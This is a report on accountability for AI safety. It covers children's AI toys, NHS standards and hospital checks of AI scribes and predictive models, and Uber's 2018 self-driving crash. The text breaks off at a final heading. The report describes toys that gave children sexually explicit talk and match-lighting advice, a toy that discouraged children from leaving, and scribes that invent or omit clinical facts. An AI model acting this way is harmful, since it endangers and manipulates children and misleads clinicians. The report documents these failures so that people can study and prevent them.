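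Kumma was back on sale in late November, less than two weeks after the report, but it was unclear which model the bear now used. Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 among the options on FoloToy's customer portal and concluded that the suspension was over. According to Gizmodo, FoloToy's website described its toys as "powered by GPT-4o". eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported that the same website described Kumma as using a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

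In March 2026 FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Futurism's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* suggests that FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened a new account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's downloadable models. It might also have reached GPT-5.1 through an intermediary, as some companies do. OpenAI did not explain the discrepancy. A suspension is much weaker if the developer can't recognise a suspended customer that returns, or can't tell the public whether the customer has returned.

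Whichever model the bear was using, it had improved by December 2025, when PIRG tested it again and found that it no longer explained kinks or how to light matches. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) and KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* describe another round of PIRG tests, published in November 2026.

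| Toy | PIRG's tests in 2025 | PIRG's tests in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma | Sexually explicit in long conversations | Cut off inappropriate talk, even in long conversations |
| Miko 3 | Deflected most questions; sometimes discouraged children from leaving | No longer clingy; parents can switch the chatbot off |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Sexually explicit | Sexually explicit again; safeguards weakened after about 20 minutes |

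FoloToy's quick recovery suggests that it could have met OpenAI's requirement from the start, and that its original failure was closer to neglect than inability. It isn't possible to say how much of the improvement came from the audit and how much from a change of model. Alilo also announced a rigorous review after its first failure, but PIRG judged that whatever it changed was insufficient. WSB-TV's *‘Would you like to learn how matches work?’* reported in April 2026 that Alilo claims on the bunny's box that the toy uses OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

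### What developers ask before granting access

OpenAI could have learned what FoloToy was making by asking before it granted access. In early 2026, PIRG tested what developers ask by signing up for access to models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. It reported in March that the first four asked "no substantive vetting questions" and requested basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how PIRG meant to use its models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy-bear chatbot on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

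The same report found more than two dozen toys that sellers advertised as running on leading AI models, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed they used Google's Gemini. Some sellers may be falsely claiming to use a well-known model. But if the claims are true, Google's outright ban was no more effective at keeping its model out of toys than OpenAI's conditional permission.

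R.J. Cross, who co-wrote both PIRG reports, told Futurism that an AI company should at least have a list of everyone who says they want to make a product for children. A dishonest customer could still lie when asked, and a suspended one could sign up through somebody else. Asking would help more with honest but inexperienced companies, which may be the larger group. If a developer knew a customer was building a toy, it could send the right guidance, require a test of hour-long conversations before launch, or watch that account more closely. In November 2026 Cross was still calling on AI companies to vet the businesses that put their models into toys.

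### What a small maker would need in order to comply

A toymaker needs to filter both what the child says and what the toy is about to answer. In late 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tested five toys sold on Amazon, and all five failed. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon pulls most children’s AI toys and tightens rules for sellers* reports that most declined to answer direct questions about sex or violence, but during games of pretend some talked about sex in detail and some acted out violence. Many children want to play pretend with a toy, so its filters have to check the whole conversation as well as the words in each message.

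The maker also has to test for long enough. In PIRG's 2026 tests, the GoLabs AI Panda stopped responding as if to a child after 30 to 40 minutes. A company that tried each question in a fresh ten-minute session would have approved both the panda and the Alilo bunny. The panda could also resume a conversation a month later, and switching it off and on did not restore its safeguards. An older brother's conversation could therefore affect what the toy says to a three-year-old the next day. Tests would have to cover several sessions and more than one user.

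This testing takes a lot of time for a small firm. If a toymaker offers three models and holds 40 one-hour test conversations with each, one person would need 120 hours, or three weeks of full-time work, not counting time to fix faults. The firm should repeat the tests whenever a developer updates a model. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm that wrote about Kumma, likewise advises companies that safety isn't a one-time test.

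Some design choices cost less than testing. FoloToy could have offered one model instead of a menu. A toy can forget each exchange after a few prompts, as Miko 3 did in 2025, or end every session after fifteen minutes. These limits make the toy duller, because it can't remember a child's favourite colour or continue yesterday's adventure. A maker that competes on lively conversation will be reluctant to adopt them, especially if it also sells a monthly subscription.

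Monitoring is harder because it requires records of what children say. Curio told KTVU, in *Experts warn against AI toys for kids*, that it keeps transcripts for 90 days for quality and safety checks and deletes them sooner if a parent asks. Banks objected when Anthropic imposed a retention period of 30 days. A company that stores nothing avoids this privacy risk but can't find out that its toy responded badly 40 minutes into a conversation.

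Parents could do some of the monitoring if the toys gave them the means. Most of the five toys the institute tested had no parental alerts, and their transcripts often left out words or whole sentences, so a parent who checked the transcript every evening could still miss an important exchange.

### Open-weight models and their conditions

The discussion so far assumes that the developer runs the model and can cut off a customer's access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights as files. Anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers without an account, so the developer receives no prompts and can't monitor conversations. A toymaker that changes the model may also take on some legal duties.

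The developer can still attach a licence. The best-known licences with conditions on use are the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) counted 174,163 model collections on Hugging Face that carried a licence in January 2024.

| Licence | Share of licensed model collections |
|---|---|
| Apache | 38.1% |
| RAIL | 24.0% |
| MIT | 17.5% |
| Creative Commons | 7.5% |

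The permissive Apache and MIT licences let people do almost anything with the files. RAIL licences spread in large part because Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, adopted one. RAIL licences covered about 42,000 collections, but some of the most popular models did not use them.

Almost all the licences with use conditions in the study had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Nearly all the restrictions simply forbade a use. A prohibition is easy to write, and a toymaker can learn from it what to avoid, but not how to set up filters or tests. OpenAI's instruction to keep minors safe also lacked that guidance, though OpenAI could enforce it with a suspension.

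*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found that researchers can now track fairly easily which licences people choose for their models, but that tracking whether anyone obeys them is much harder. The necessary tools are "severely lacking", partly because there is no reliable way to trace a model or its output back to its source. The paper suggests that frustrated developers may instead deliberately weaken a model in the areas they worry about. Such a limit would be part of the model's files and require no action from the toymaker, but people can remove built-in safeguards from an open-weight model.

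### How licence terms disappear

Even a toymaker that wants to obey the licence may not know its terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces licences from training datasets, through models, to the applications built on them. It covers 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, and 140,000 software projects on GitHub. At each step, it compares the licence terms with those of the material being reused.

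In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, restrictive terms disappeared because the makers published the application under a permissive licence.

Suppose a model's licence forbids its use in products for children under 13. A programmer builds a storytelling application on it and publishes the code under an MIT licence. A toymaker finds the application, reads the MIT licence, and puts the software in a teddy bear. The model's age restriction may still apply, so the toymaker could be breaking a rule it has never seen. The model's developer doesn't know about the bear, and the programmer may not either.

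The 35.5% covers restrictive licence terms of all kinds, including requirements to credit the original author or share changes, so it doesn't show how often safety conditions in particular are lost. It doesn't measure harmful use either, because a project can lose a clause and still respect it. The study also covers only applications whose code is public, which excludes most commercial toys. Still, a condition that is lost this often before it reaches the next user is a poor safeguard on its own.

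Jewitt and colleagues also built a prototype program that compares almost 200 kinds of licence clause. It can resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts they found in applications, which would help a small company without a lawyer. But the toymaker can only learn the rule from a corrected licence file, and someone still has to find out what the bear says after forty minutes.

### Who should do the work

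There is a good case for making product makers responsible for their users' safety. A toymaker chooses the age group, writes the character's instructions, designs the microphone and the off switch, and receives the complaints. A model's developer serves customers with opposite needs. A nurse may want frank answers about drugs and sex from the same model that must avoid both subjects in a teddy bear, and a filter strict enough for three-year-olds would block answers the nurse needs. OpenAI holds the companies that make toys responsible for keeping children safe. Kumma's improvement and Curio's earlier results suggest that a toymaker can do this.

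Many small product makers can't meet developers' safety requirements, or at least don't. The shortage of expertise that Deng and colleagues describe is worst in start-ups. Engineers at Miko told WSB-TV that they had designed their own model from scratch, which most toy companies couldn't do. Common Sense Media (2026) found in January that 27% of the AI toy outputs in its tests were unsuitable for children, even though every toy had guardrails on sensitive topics. Cross complained that AI companies say their chatbots aren't for children and then leave "unvetted third parties" to make them safe.

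Toymakers also duplicate a great deal of work. Murray and colleagues put the number of AI toy companies in China alone at more than 1,500. If each has to discover for itself that safeguards fade in long conversations, many will find out only when a customer reports a problem. A developer could write one set of child-safety tests, including long sessions and pretend play, and give it to every toymaker that signs up. Each toymaker would then mainly have to test what it had added. Developers of open-weight models could publish the same tests with their model weights, though they couldn't make anyone run them.

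Shops can enforce a rule whatever model a toy uses. In early December 2026, after the autumn's tests and a letter from more than 155 groups and experts, Amazon began removing children's AI toys from brands it had not approved. The policy covers toys whose AI features parents can switch off, and toys labelled for ages 14 and up but marketed to younger children. To win approval, a brand must offer age-appropriate interactions, follow privacy law, and let parents control what the toy does and what data it collects, according to 24tv.ua's *Amazon прибирає з продажу іграшки зі штучним інтелектом через загрози для дітей*.

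Amazon's first removals included toys from Alilo, GoLabs, Miko and Curio. The Miko and Curio toys had done comparatively well in PIRG's 2025 tests. Rachel Franz of the advocacy group Fairplay said a few AI toys had slipped through and it was unclear how Amazon would approve brands in future (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). A maker can also sell from its own website, as FoloToy did with Kumma.

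Two US states have gone further, with bans that apply however good a toy's filters are. The Los Angeles Times' *AI toys infiltrate holiday gifts* (2026) reports that California will ban the manufacture and sale of toys with AI companion chatbots for children under 16 for four years from 1 January 2027, and that New York's governor signed a five-year ban in November on such toys for children aged 12 and under.

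## Hospitals asked to check AI tools they did not build

Hospitals are better placed than toymakers to check a product that somebody else built, because they employ clinicians, keep detailed records and already investigate accidents. Hospitals in England have also had national rules for these checks since 2009, when the National Health Service (NHS) introduced two safety standards for health software. But in 2025, about 70% of the digital products in use in English NHS organisations had no record of the checks that either standard requires.

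### The two English standards

DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the product. Both standards follow the same method. A clinical safety officer, who is a clinician trained in digital safety, uses a hazard log to list the ways the product could harm a patient, rate each risk and record what will reduce it. A clinical safety case report then sets out the argument that the product is safe.

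A manufacturer can write one report and give it to every customer, but each hospital has to write its own because a tool that is safe in a quiet clinic may be dangerous in a crowded emergency department.

The two reports are linked by precautions that the manufacturer relies on the hospital to take. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) calls these "transferred risk control measures". Shahidipour, a regulatory specialist at NHS England, which runs the health service, explains that the manufacturer must tell the hospital about these measures and the hospital must assess and implement them. Each measure is an assumption of use because the manufacturer's safety argument depends on it.

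Standards bodies pass on risks in a similar way. PRSB's *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, written for a national standard on referral letters, leaves certain hazards to whoever implements the standard. The accompanying hazard log contains guidance on these hazards, and the report says it is important that this guidance become a requirement.

### A wrong dose, from the manufacturer to the hospital

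Suppose a hospital buys an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. A patient says she takes 15 mg of a drug, and the scribe writes 50 mg.

Scribes do make mistakes like this. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports a test with simulated patients in which a scribe recorded a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) describes a clinic where the scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into "plantenzorg", the Dutch word for plant care. A doctor would spot the wrong word at once but could easily miss the wrong dose. However, *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) compared six products and reports no wrong numbers, although all six left things out.

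The entries below are invented, but the steps are those of the two standards.

| Step | Who is responsible | What the record might say |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the hazard | Manufacturer's safety officer | The note may state a wrong dose, and the patient may receive an overdose |
| Build in a control | Manufacturer | The scribe highlights every dose in the draft |
| Transfer a control | Manufacturer, in its safety case report | A clinician must check each dose before signing the note |
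| Assess the hazard locally | Hospital's safety officer | Emergency doctors often sign notes between patients and may not read them closely |
| Add local controls | Hospital | Staff training; a monthly audit; a pharmacist checks new prescriptions |
| Accept the remaining risk | Hospital's senior management | Deploy in clinics now, and in the emergency department only after the audit |

The hospital's safety officer carries out the local assessment, but the standards make "top management" accountable for what the organisation deploys.

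If the emergency department can't check every dose, the hospital has to reduce the risk to an acceptable level some other way. It could, for example, stop the scribe from filling in the medicines section or keep the tool out of that department. RDaSH, an NHS trust (an organisation that runs hospitals or other services) in northern England, handles the risks of clinical software through its existing risk management and governance arrangements wherever practical, so a problem that its safety officer can't solve would presumably reach the same managers as any other serious risk. Official NHS advice is that if a product doesn't meet the standards, "you should not adopt it."

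NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* says organisations that lack the tools or skills for DCB0160 can get help from their integrated care board, the body that plans health services for the area. Hospitals may run pilots for up to four months, but pilots are not exempt from compliance.

If the wrong dose reaches the patient, much of the responsibility falls on the hospital and the doctor. The same guidance warns that NHS organisations may be liable for claims arising from AI products, and advises them to agree the supplier's share of liability in the contract. NHS England tells clinicians that they are professionally responsible for the information a scribe collects on their behalf. According to SSLMCs, which represents local family doctors, a June 2025 notice from NHS England made the deploying organisation or the individual clinician liable for using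 a non-compliant scribe. A manufacturer that writes "a clinician must check each dose" therefore passes on the task and probably some of the blame.

### What the 2025 compliance study found

Nobody monitors compliance with the two standards centrally. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (*Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, 2025) sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England in early 2025 to find out how many products had been through the process. Public bodies are legally required to answer such requests, and 204 did. They reported 14,747 deployments in total, with a product counted once for each organisation that used it.

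| Evidence of assurance | Share of deployments with data |
|---|---|
| Both standards | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's report only | 8.7% |
| Hospital's report only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because different numbers of organisations answered each question.)

The average organisation had fully assured about 35% of its products, roughly twice the overall share, so organisations with many products must have assured a smaller share of them. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance, and 16 had no fully assured products.

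The study covers all digital health products, from record systems to apps, and doesn't report separately on AI. It also counts documents without assessing their quality, so a report may be a template with the hospital's name filled in. A missing report doesn't prove that a product is dangerous. The figures are still the best available measure of whether hospitals carry out a check that national rules require of them, and AI scribes have to go through the same process.

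The organisations' comments help explain the gap. One thought suppliers should provide the manufacturer's report by default, so it did not ask for it when buying software. Another began clinical safety work only in 2022 and applied it to new systems and upgrades. A third had asked suppliers for the documents and found they didn't exist. Some organisations counted only a handful of core systems as falling under the rules, and trusts' totals ranged from three products to 1,115.

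Oskrochi and colleagues criticize these answers because the definitions are written down and the legal duty dates from 2012. But they point out that later official guidance limited the rules to products that influence care in "real-time or near-real-time", a condition absent from the original specification. A trust that read only the guidance could have left products out in good faith.

Old software is the hardest part of the backlog. A council of clinical safety officers argued in 2024 that systems which had run for years without trouble probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that faults can stay hidden for a long time. An error in one system's version of QRISK2, a heart disease risk calculator, went undiscovered for seven years and affected at least 260,000 people.

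The largest fully compliant organisation had 50 products, and more than half the organisations in the study had 50 or fewer. Those organisations could probably comply if they gave the work priority. But if each safety case took one officer two weeks, a trust with 1,115 products would have a backlog of more than 40 years. Such a trust could still refuse to buy products that come without the manufacturer's report, since this takes little more than asking for the report.

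### Mandatory standards with a weak legal duty

NHS England describes the standards as mandatory, but its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026) explains that health bodies are legally required only to "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. This means they must take the standards seriously but may depart from them for a good reason.

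Parliament has since provided for stronger duties. One change, in force since 7 July 2025, replaces "have regard to" with "must comply". Another, in force since 5 February 2026, allows the duty to cover companies that supply the software. Neither changes what the 2018 versions of the two standards require, but NHS England expects future revisions to use the new powers. From 29 June to 11 September 2026, it consulted on revising both standards.

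In 11 focus groups held for the review in 2025, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers all wanted the standards to stay mandatory. They asked for stricter requirements where the risk is high and more flexibility elsewhere, rules on AI, and clearer consequences for not complying. People rarely ask for tougher enforcement of rules they must follow. Those who already comply may be tired of competing with those who don't, but people who volunteer for a focus group on safety standards are unlikely to be typical.

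### Which US hospitals test their models

A model that predicts which patients will get worse may do well at the hospital where its developer trained it but badly at another with older patients or different equipment. A hospital can check for this by comparing the model's predictions with what happened to its own patients. In a study published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues examined how many US hospitals do so, using 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey.

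About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, meaning worse results for some groups of patients, according to Healthcare Dive.

A government analysis of the same survey and its 2024 successor, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), separates hospitals that tested most of their models from those that tested only a few.

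| Hospitals using predictive AI that tested | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Some or few models for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Some or few models for bias | 29% | 17% |

The 44% in Nong and colleagues' study therefore probably leaves out hospitals that tested some of their models for bias. Progress between the two years came almost entirely from hospitals testing more of their models. The share that tested any model for accuracy rose only from 80% to 82%.

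Most of the remaining hospitals said they didn't know whether the tests had been done. In 2024, 15% answered "don't know" about accuracy and 21% about bias, even though the respondent was usually the chief information officer. Three quarters of hospitals named more than one person or group as accountable for evaluating AI, and a quarter named four. Several reviewers may catch more faults than one, but if the chief information officer can't say whether anybody tested a model, it is unclear who would report that nobody had.

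Money and expertise explain much of why some hospitals test their AI tools more than others. Nong and colleagues found more local testing at hospitals with high profit margins and at those belonging to a larger group. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that built their own models tested more often than those using one supplied with their electronic record system. A hospital that can build a model already has the data and analysts to test it. Chang and colleagues found that in 2024, small, rural and independent hospitals were also less likely to report testing.

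Some hospitals may have chosen not to test. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists possible reasons suggested by Nong's team, including cost and a lack of technical capacity, but also no financial incentive to test and a belief that nobody requires it. The survey can't show how much each reason matters. It also relies on hospitals' own reports, and only about half of those invited in 2024 replied.

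These figures cover predictive models, but hospitals have since been quick to adopt generative AI as well. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that by 2025, 73% of US hospitals used AI scribes and 42% used AI to draft messages to patients. A hospital can score a prediction against what later happened, but no single score can cover all the ways a drafted message can go wrong. The usual safeguard is to have a clinician read the draft.

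### Twenty doctors and four planted errors

In its guidance, NHS England tells hospitals to make sure users review and approve an AI scribe's output before anyone acts on it. Biro and colleagues tested how well a similar check works for messages to patients, in an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit them before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors.

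Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in the AI-drafted messages. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. Another overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last gave information about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

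PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that doctors missed, on average, two thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four drafts. Five noticed the problem in the reply about the child.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital that uses edit counts to judge how carefully staff review drafts would have recorded those doctors as careful.

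Afterwards 90% of the doctors said that they trusted the tool and 75% thought its drafts were safe to use.

The experiment was small and the patients were fictional. A doctor who knew the child or could be sued might have reacted differently. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained a planted error, and if a real tool makes serious mistakes less often, doctors will have less reason to stay alert for them. The miss rate may differ in ordinary practice, but it was high enough that a manufacturer shouldn't assume review will catch most errors.

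### What newer studies of AI scribes add

Doctors using a scribe have an advantage over those in the experiment, because they can compare the draft with what they remember of the conversation. Clinicians edited most scribe-drafted notes before signing them, according to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026). *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026) compared drafts with final notes from 200 consultations and found that clinicians changed clinical facts, such as test orders, symptoms and prescriptions, far more often than style. So review does remove real errors, but a study of edits cannot count the errors that clinicians missed.

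To find errors the doctor missed, someone has to check notes after the doctor has signed them, or test the doctor with known errors. Few hospitals have the staff to do much of this. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians checked 356 of 7,545 notes, or 4.7%, during a two-month pilot. It also matters who does the checking. The clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026) considered their scribe safe provided that someone examined every note, because it occasionally invented or omitted things. But the study measured safety by asking clinicians to audit and report on their own notes, and a doctor who missed a wrong dose when signing a note may miss it again in an audit.

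### Why doctors miss errors

Biro and colleagues attribute the misses partly to automation complacency, a drop in attention that grows as a tool becomes more reliable. Drivers who supervise automated cars have the same problem. A doctor who has read 14 good drafts reasonably expects the fifteenth to be fine, and reads it faster.

A plausible draft can also steer the diagnosis. Without a draft, a doctor reading a parent's message about a vomiting child has to think of possible causes. If a reply about stomach viruses is already on the screen, the doctor only has to decide whether it looks right, and it would look right for most vomiting children.

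Time pressure makes both problems worse. The researchers suggest that overworked doctors may welcome any tool that seems likely to ease their workload, whatever its risks. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it, because their experiment doesn't separate the effect of workload from that of trust.

The way hospitals justify buying these tools adds to the pressure. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (2026) reports a study in which ambient scribes shortened appointments by 8.2% and let emergency departments see 13.4% more patients per shift. If a hospital fills the time saved with more patients, its doctors can't spend that time checking doses.

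AI-drafted messages may save doctors little time that they could spend on checking. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes research at New York University that found a saving of about 20 seconds per reply, though reviewing and editing may cancel out some of it. A 2026 analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, summarised by the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, found that drafts can add editing work. Checking a message against the patient's record will probably use up the 20 seconds saved, so the requirement to review conflicts directly with the aim of saving time.

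### Shared checks and supplier lists

Many hospitals buy the same products, so they could share much of the work. Oskrochi and colleagues propose a central database of manufacturers' reports, and a way for trusts to exchange their own assessments and warn each other about incidents. This would help more with hazards that are the same everywhere, such as a scribe that confuses "fifteen" and "fifty", than with local ones. Trusts may also copy assessments that don't fit their own circumstances. The study mentions some that adopted another organisation's safety case without adapting it.

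The MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, runs a joint testing programme called the AI Airlock to study AI medical products before deciding how to regulate them. Its *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report* covers work on AI systems that make things up. The MHRA intends the findings to inform a national commission on AI rules in healthcare, so hospitals are likely to benefit later and indirectly. A shared service that tested an AI scribe on a hospital's behalf would help a small trust more, but the trust would still have to find out how the tool behaves with its own staff and patients.

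NHS England has also set up a national list of scribe suppliers, which opened on 16 January 2026 with 19 companies, Pharmacy Business reported. A supplier must meet the manufacturer's standard, register its product as a medical device, supply evidence of benefit in an NHS setting, and add safeguards against misuse. The most basic failure found in the compliance study was that about three quarters of deployments with data had no manufacturer's report on record. The list should help with this because hospitals can look up the documents in one place.

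The suppliers on this list certify themselves. NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete and endorses none of them, though a hospital could easily mistake the list for one of approved products. Each hospital still has to write its own safety case. NHS England's planning framework directs NHS organisations to adopt scribes "at pace". NHS England said in its guidance that it would publish example hazard logs and safety cases in early 2026, but in May its website still listed them among documents to come during 2026 and 2027. A hospital that adopted a scribe quickly would have had to write its safety case without those examples.

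### Better tools and narrower uses

Vendors can also make errors rarer. The scribe that recorded 145 mg as 160 mg was an improved design that used video as well as sound, to capture the medicine packets patients held up. It got 46 of 2,160 pieces of information wrong, about 2%. If the errors were spread evenly, a medication history with 20 pieces of information would contain at least one error about a third of the time, so someone still has to check.

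Doctors also tend to check a tool less carefully when it is more reliable. Suppose a scribe writes 20 wrong doses in 1,000 notes and doctors catch half of them, leaving ten in patients' records. A better scribe writes only five wrong doses in 1,000 notes, but the doctors have relaxed and catch just one, leaving four. Patients are safer with the better tool, but doctors now catch a fifth of its errors instead of half. If the manufacturer claimed that doctors would still catch half, it would be wrong, and the hospital could not easily tell.

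A hospital can restrict the tool to tasks where errors matter less or are easier to spot. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that some clinicians already do this themselves, often limiting the scribe to sections of the note where they consider it reliable. The hospital in the example could let the scribe write up the patient's account of her symptoms and take the doses from the pharmacy's records. This wouldn't depend on a tired doctor noticing a wrong dose, but the hospital would save less time and would need software to connect the two systems.

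The hospital also needs a safety officer with enough standing to insist on such a limit. Oskrochi and colleagues note that officers typically qualify after only 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online, and may then have to challenge senior managers during a purchase. They recommend better training, protected time for the work, and a rule that only experienced officers assess the more complex products.

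## The safety driver in Uber's 2018 fatal crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber relied on Rafaela Vasquez, the employee in the driver's seat, to brake if the car did not, but she was looking away from the road until about a second before the impact. A person supervising a self-driving test car may have only two seconds to react, after hours in which nothing went wrong.

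The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's sensor recordings and video of the driver to reconstruct the drive to within fractions of a second.

### What Uber required of the driver

Uber's self-driving unit built the software and ran the test cars, so it was both developer and deployer. The software did all the driving on routes that Uber had mapped. The operator had to watch the road and the software's behaviour, take over in an emergency, and report anything unusual on a tablet. Uber told operators to hold their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake so they could take over faster. Uber also banned phone use.

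Operators trained for at least three weeks and practised on a closed course, using motorised dummies, to spot pedestrians crossing in the wrong place. The software could detect pedestrians, but its design did not account for people crossing away from a marked crossing. Testing it on city streets was therefore acceptable only if somebody was ready to make up for its gaps, which made the operator's attention an assumption of use.

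### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The speed limit was 45 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected Herzberg; the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | It reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | It classified her as a vehicle again |
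| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, at first a stationary one |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, with no room left to steer around her; it held back braking |
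| 0.2 | 40.5 | It sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Vasquez turned the steering wheel |

Before the alarm, the car slowed slightly for a right turn on its route, not in response to Herzberg.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software failed to predict where she was going. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane, although she was walking steadily across the road.

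The software then limited its own braking to 0.71 g, about three quarters of what the car could manage on that road. If avoiding a crash required harder braking, the software waited one second while it checked whether the danger was real or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. Uber called the step "action suppression" and had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to.

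When the one-second delay ended, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit. Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. The car was then about 12 feet from Herzberg, too close for anyone to respond to the alarm in time. Vasquez had already looked up before it sounded. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

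### Safeguards that Uber removed

The test car was a Volvo XC90, which came with Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's software switched both off whenever it was driving. The two companies said this was because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, recreated the crash on a closed course and found that a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed substantially. Within nine months of the crash, Uber and Volvo also resolved the technical conflict that had seemed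 to rule out the Volvo safeguards. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's commands would take priority.

Uber had also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Until autumn 2017, one operator watched the road while the other recorded the software's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet, gave both jobs to the driver, and used the change to put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, GM's self-driving company, still used two people. A lone operator had to look away from the road now and then to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague in the car who would notice them using a phone.

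The work was repetitive. Vasquez had completed the same loop 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had travelled it about 50,000 times. Company rules allowed up to ten hours of driving and required a break only after four and a half.

A camera in each car filmed the operator, but managers rarely watched the recordings, usually only after somebody reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber's disciplinary policy called for dismissal, but the company dismissed only nine of them and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

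### What Vasquez was doing

Vasquez's personal phone streamed a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the entire trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the NTSB said she had put the phone. On the lap before the crash, she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

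She told investigators that the phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records show that she had not touched it. Her lawyers later said that the show was only playing in the background while she read work messages on a company phone. On any of these accounts, she was not watching the road, which was her main task. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash.

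Vasquez could therefore have met the requirement that night, but it is less clear that Uber could expect its operators to meet it throughout every shift.

### The limits of sustained attention

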